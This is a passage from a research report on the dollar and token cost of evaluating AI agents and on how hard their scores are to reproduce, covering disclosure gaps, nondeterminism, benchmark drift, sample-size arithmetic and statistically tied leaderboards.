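Cost comparisons between systems also remain useful as prices fall. If every price fell tenfold, Opus 5 would still cost four times as much as Sol at xhigh effort on ASI-Bench. In practice, prices fall unevenly. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. This is another reason to publish token counts alongside dollars.

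### How rarely papers disclose cost

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored papers that introduced eight well-known agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks without agents. Each paper received 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure or 0 for none on each of five kinds of information: the exact benchmark, the scaffold and its environment, the model settings, the cost, and the reasons for failures. To get full marks for cost, a paper needed to report only token counts, a dollar figure or the running time.

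All eight agent papers scored 0 for cost. Their average score across all five categories was 0.38, compared with 0.66 for the four older benchmarks. The auditors found omissions but no false statements, and concluded that the best remedy is software that records the missing details automatically, as HAL's does.

The zero scores for cost are somewhat uncertain. One auditor scored all the papers in a single pass. For OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor had only the abstract and the code repository, and would have missed a cost figure in the body of the paper. AgentBench stated how many model calls an evaluation needs, which Moghadasi and Ghaderi considered counting as partial disclosure. They gave one older benchmark full marks for reporting the compute used in training, but gave SWE-bench none for reporting the same kind of figure.

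Even so, the overall pattern is consistent with AISI's larger survey, in which few sources stated a cost limit. Published code doesn't make up for the missing information, because it doesn't record what a run consumed. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that code had been released for 83% of them, but random seeds or run records for only 38%, so outsiders could not reconstruct the token counts for most of the systems.

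### What authors should report

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each published result, which software fills in from public sources as far as possible. To make a result repeatable, the record needs at least the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For agents, it also needs the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

When the team applied this standard to 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required item. None of the agent results included the plan or the limits. In the 180 cases where both the model's developer and an outside evaluator reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators supplied 17% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none. Some of these gaps may arise because the software did not collect details that appear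 in the original reports.

A stated limit doesn't show how much a run used. The agents in RECLAIM, for example, left most of their GPU time unused. A run can also exceed its limit. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) explains that a scaffold can't stop the last call from overshooting if it checks the budget only after each call. Authors therefore need to report both the limit and the actual use.

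A second proposal, from Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, is that researchers declare several budget levels before a study begins and test all of them on the same tasks. Researchers would keep the model family, tools, data and scoring the same at every budget, and fix the rules for stopping and retrying in advance. They would report the costs of models, computing, tools and human work separately, with the uncertainty in each, and then plot a Pareto frontier. Where possible, the people judging the results would not know which budget produced them. Yao and colleagues have not yet tested this protocol themselves.

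Declaring the budget levels in advance prevents authors from choosing a favorable one after seeing the results. Without this rule, the developers of system A from the first section could make it look better than system B by publishing only the $5 result. The proposal requires several levels because they could otherwise declare $5 as their only one.

Other researchers already use parts of this approach. The materials study fixed its limits on processor time, tokens and dollars before any agent started, and published a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan so that nobody could change it unnoticed. *BudgetBench* (2026), which compares ways of managing an agent's memory, sets five budgets from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. Evaluators are meant to report every method at every budget, including budgets that the method exceeds.

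## Repeating an evaluation when each run is expensive

Another team cannot tell from an evaluation's cost whether they would get the same result. They might want to replay the original run exactly, find out whether a new run would score about the same, or check the claim on a smaller budget.

Scores can vary far more between runs of an agent than between retrainings of a program it delivered. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Retraining a delivered program reproduced its accuracy score to within about 0.0002. When the same agent started over with the same model and instructions, the standard deviation between runs was typically 0.0107, about fifty times as large. In one comparison, a run cost between 8 cents and $1.86, so almost anyone could afford to repeat it. With METR's speedrun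 agents, timing a finished program again was cheap, but a second run of the agent could have cost another $10,000.

### Sampling and rounding

A language model normally picks each token at random, favoring likelier ones. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much this randomness changes evaluation scores, using three open-weight models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in all. The best and worst of ten identical evaluations differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

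Scores on individual tasks vary much more between runs than averages do. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one evaluation five times and found a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. On a single task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

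Bjarnason and colleagues found about as much variation at temperature zero, even though the model then always takes the most likely token, which should make runs identical. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens before the outputs diverged. The run that continued with "Let me search" searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the run that continued with "Let me check" searched the whole directory and solved the task. Temperature zero also lowered one model's score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so it can change what an evaluation measures. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

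The remaining differences come from rounding. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in a different order gives a different sum. When two tokens are almost equally likely, such an error can change which one the model picks, and all later tokens depend on that choice. The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server is processing together, which a customer cannot control. The company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), identifies this varying load as the main reason hosted models answer the same prompt differently.

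Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Across these setups, the accuracy of a small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 points on AIME 2024 and 1 point on MATH-500. AIME has only 30 questions, so 9 points is a difference of fewer than three correct answers. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation disappeared on AIME and fell to 0.1 points on MATH-500.

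The server's operator can also force it to add numbers in a fixed order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this slows inference by 34% on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' earlier version. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exactly reproducing large models is a tractable engineering problem. A deterministic model is not enough to make an agent's runs repeatable, though, because a tool that returns slightly different text will also change the course of the run.

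### Changing tools and models

Some tasks stop working after their release. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had passed extensive review. They found 12 tasks affected by later changes to software packages, online services or web content. An agent can fail such a task however capable it is. In total, 28 tasks needed repair, some because of other faults such as tests that rejected valid solutions. The repairs changed agents' scores by up to 12 points and their ranks by up to three places, although the overall order of 19 agents stayed much the same.

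Models also change, and outsiders may not notice. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of every agent and the name of every model, but the hosting services chose which build answered without disclosing it. The variation they measured therefore includes any changes the hosts made during the study. An evaluator who repeats a test a month later can't tell an updated model from an unlucky run without enough repetitions to rule out chance.

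Once a provider retires a model, outsiders cannot run it again unless its weights are public. They never had access to the internal models behind several of the mathematical results described earlier, though they can still check the proofs. Retirement also makes it harder to measure progress. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined 57 model cards from seven laboratories. Model cards are the documents that accompany new models. In a typical card, only a third of the agent results used the same benchmark, version, tasks and scaffold as the card for the laboratory's previous flagship model. A fair comparison for the rest would require running the old model again.

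### Time limits on different hardware

When a benchmark limits elapsed time, a slow server or network leaves the agent less time to work. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) traced some failures on Terminal-Bench 2.0 to slow model calls, retries and parallel runs that shared one internet connection. Removing the time and memory limits raised scores by 5 to 10 points.

Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed runs on the repaired benchmark had run out of time. With GPT-5.4, the Codex scaffold scored about 20 points higher than the simpler Terminus-2. Most of that gap disappeared when they allowed runs up to 32 times as long, so Codex's advantage was mainly speed.

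Memory limits also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The model scored 6 points higher under the most generous setting than under the strictest. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes and barely affected the score. Beyond that, agents began to solve tasks with methods that need a lot of memory. Anthropic also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, but did not measure this. It recommends treating leads of less than 3 points with suspicion unless the settings match.

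*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests limiting an agent's opportunities to act instead of its time in seconds, which makes the limit independent of hardware. It also recommends reporting success against elapsed time, because users care about real delays.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two systems each succeed about half the time, and an evaluator wants to detect a difference of 5 percentage points. If all runs are independent, the number needed for each system is

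n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the success rate and d the difference. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.05, n is about 1,570. At $15 a run, that is $23,550 per system, or $47,100 for both. Detecting half the difference takes four times as many runs.

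Running both systems on the same tasks reduces the number, because a task that is hard for one system is usually hard for the other, and the shared difficulty cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one result from the other. At a 50% success rate, the variance of a single result is 0.25. Suppose half of it comes from differences in difficulty between tasks and half from chance within a task, and the two systems' success rates across tasks have a correlation of 0.75. With K runs per task, the variance of the difference on one task is

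2 × 0.125 × (1 − 0.75) + 2 × 0.125/K = 0.0625 + 0.25/K

Putting this in place of 2p(1 − p) gives the number of tasks:

| Design | Tasks | Runs per system | Cost per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each system | 1,570 | 1,570 | $23,550 |
| Same tasks, 1 run each | 982 | 982 | $14,730 |
| Same tasks, 2 runs each | 589 | 1,178 | $17,670 |
| Same tasks, 5 runs each | 354 | 1,770 | $26,550 |
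| Same tasks, 10 runs each | 275 | 2,750 | $41,250 |

Running both systems on the same tasks saves more than a third of the cost. Repeating each task reduces the number of tasks needed but raises the total cost, and with fewer than 197 tasks no number of repetitions is enough. Repetition shrinks only the 0.25/K term. The 0.0625 term remains because a different selection of tasks might have favored the other system. On a benchmark with 48 tasks, the size of FrontierCS 2, one run per task could reliably detect only a difference of about 23 points under these assumptions, and unlimited repetition would lower that to about 10. Running 48 tasks 33 times each produces 1,584 results, but they are not all independent. *evalci* (2026), a description of software for such calculations, warns that treating them as independent understates the error.

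Repetition is more worthwhile when the two systems are similar. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that random variation between runs of the same task usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of tasks does. For two models near 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems, the smallest statistically significant difference was 11 points without pairing or averaging, 8 points with either one, and between 2 and 4 points with both. When two models had started from the same checkpoint, the choice of tasks contributed about a sixth as much noise as the variation between runs. In the calculation above, that ratio would lower the minimum from 197 tasks to 22. Repeating a few dozen tasks can therefore be sensible for testing a small change to one system, but it is a poor way to compare two unrelated systems.

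An evaluator who cares only about one fixed set of tasks can ignore the noise from task selection. For SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36. At $15 per task attempt, the 4,500 attempts needed to detect a 2-point difference would cost $67,500 per agent, and the 18,000 needed for a 1-point difference would cost $270,000.

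Even on one task, ranking agents takes far more runs than getting a good program. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each and estimated that telling the agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each. With three runs each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. But making three attempts and keeping the best program that obeyed the data rules raised the median score by 0.0081, most of a standard deviation.

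### Evaluations with too few runs

Few researchers can pay for hundreds of extra runs. Yuan and colleagues note that many report a single run to save compute, and Bjarnason and colleagues call this standard practice for agents. The single ShinkaEvolve runs in the $20 comparison are one example. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) repeated its comparison five times, but on only 50 sampled software issues, "due to budget constraints". The three agents' standard deviations ranged from 2.0 to 3.4 points.

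Zhou and colleagues ran most systems on ASI-Bench three times but the expensive Claude Opus 5 only once. With full instructions, Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by half a point, but the older Opus 4.8 had a standard deviation of 6.3 points in the same setting. If Opus 5's scores vary by a similar amount, its lead is too small to show that it is better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Cost can also limit which questions researchers ask. Buchanan and colleagues tested longer time limits on only some of their 19 agents. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast agents operate computers, could not cover every combination of model, scaffold and reasoning effort.

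### Top-ten agents too close to rank

Leaderboards have the same shortage of data. Dong and colleagues rescored the released runs of eight benchmarks. On three of them (SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use), they tested the order of the top ten and found no agent significantly better than the one ranked just below it. On SWE-bench Verified, the largest gap between adjacent agents was 1.4 points, while the test needed a gap of about 6.3 points to reach 80% power.

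The verifier's errors were larger than the gaps between agents' scores. For the median agent on SWE-bench Verified, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the patches that had originally passed. Among the top 30 agents, 18 neighboring pairs had different scores and could change order. Correcting the verdicts reversed eight of them. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbors was mostly noise. Dong and colleagues recommend publishing groups of statistically tied agents instead of exact ranks.

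They also propose getting more information from each run. Many tests measure a quantity, such as a program's running time, and then record only whether it passed a threshold. Their graded score keeps the quantity:

s = min(3, max(0, log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base)))

Here J is the agent's result, J_base is a baseline's result and J_ref is a strong reference solution's result. A run that fails the acceptance check scores 0. If the baseline takes 80 seconds and the reference 40, an agent's program that takes 60 seconds scores 0.42 and one that takes 20 seconds scores 2. A program that takes 5 seconds would score 4, but the formula caps it at 3 so that one task can't dominate the average. An evaluator times the baseline and reference on the same machine as the agent's program, which largely removes the effect of hardware speed.

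On ALE-Bench's 40 programming contests, pass/fail scoring against the median human left the top ten agents tied. The graded score split them into three groups, as did the contests' own scoring. Graded scoring helps mainly when many agents already beat the reference. On MLE-bench, medals split the top ten into four groups, while the graded score split them into three. Many tasks also have no suitable quantity to grade, and only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had one.

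Dong and colleagues then ran four models three times each on 13 of those 18 tasks, which took 156 runs and cost about $115. The three models that tied on pass rate succeeded in every run of one task, but the median speedup was 10.9 for Opus 5's programs and 1.3 for the others'. Across all 13 tasks, the graded score separated four of the six pairs of models and pass-or-fail scoring separated three, though the extra pair was borderline. A graded score can show large differences on single tasks for very little money, but the evidence that it ranks models better on a small budget is still weak.

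### What each remedy can fix

Released logs let others inspect the original run and score it again without paying for a new one, as Dong and colleagues did. But logs can't show whether a new run would succeed, and most of the research systems that Ding and colleagues examined don't come with them. With a saved state, researchers can also replay part of a run. In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) restored 141 failed runs to the step before a suspected error, corrected the error and let the agent continue. The agent then succeeded in 65 cases. Because a continuation can succeed by luck, such a test also needs continuations from the same step without the correction.

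Frozen environments let evaluators replay tool responses and keep new runs comparable with old ones. They are less realistic, as Buchanan and colleagues point out, because an agent that searches a saved copy of the web is not dealing with the live one. When a task has to use live services, maintainers can check it before each evaluation by running its known solution, which requires no model calls. If the solution fails, the task has broken.

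Frozen versions can also reduce the cost of re-evaluation when a benchmark changes. Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's version numbers have indicated what each update requires. A change to the agent's environment requires new runs, a change to the verifier requires regrading the old runs, and a change to the documentation leaves the old scores valid.

**Small task subsets** mainly make checking cheaper. Suppose that on 60 of 100 tasks, two systems either both always succeed or both always fail. Any difference in their scores comes from the other 40, so running only those saves 60% of the cost, and a 5-point gap on the full benchmark becomes 12.5 points on the subset. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites evidence that tasks of medium difficulty preserve the order of a leaderboard at lower cost, and proposes stopping runs early once their outcome is predictable. But a subset chosen using old systems may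 leave out the tasks that a new one has learned to solve. cua-speedrun tested its subsets on agents that were not used to choose them, and still warns that the subsets may need new validation as agents improve.

**Open-weight reference models** can help with all three aims, provided that the evaluator runs them on their own hardware. Nobody can withdraw the weights, deterministic software can reproduce the output, and a small model is cheap to run. They also reveal changes in the benchmark, because if an unchanged model's score shifts by more than chance allows, something else must have changed. Dong and colleagues used three reference agents to put an old and a harder half of ALE-Bench on one scale. The result was within 1 to 3 points of that from rerunning every old model. However, a reference model can't confirm a closed model's score.

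Confidence intervals show how far a new run's score might differ, but they do not make a run replayable or cheaper. They also need to include the relevant sources of noise. An interval calculated from repeated runs on the same tasks does not show how much scores would vary on other tasks. Questions that share a text or a code base are not independent, and Miller found that accounting for this could triple the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

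None of these methods lets a small team repeat the largest evaluations in full. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, one leaderboard evaluation took 6.5 billion tokens with Opus 5 and 21.6 billion with Sonnet 5. At the average price per token of the 100-round run in the first section, these would cost about $5,000 and $16,500. Grants support the leaderboard runs, and most of the funders are AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models can be ranked on the leaderboard.
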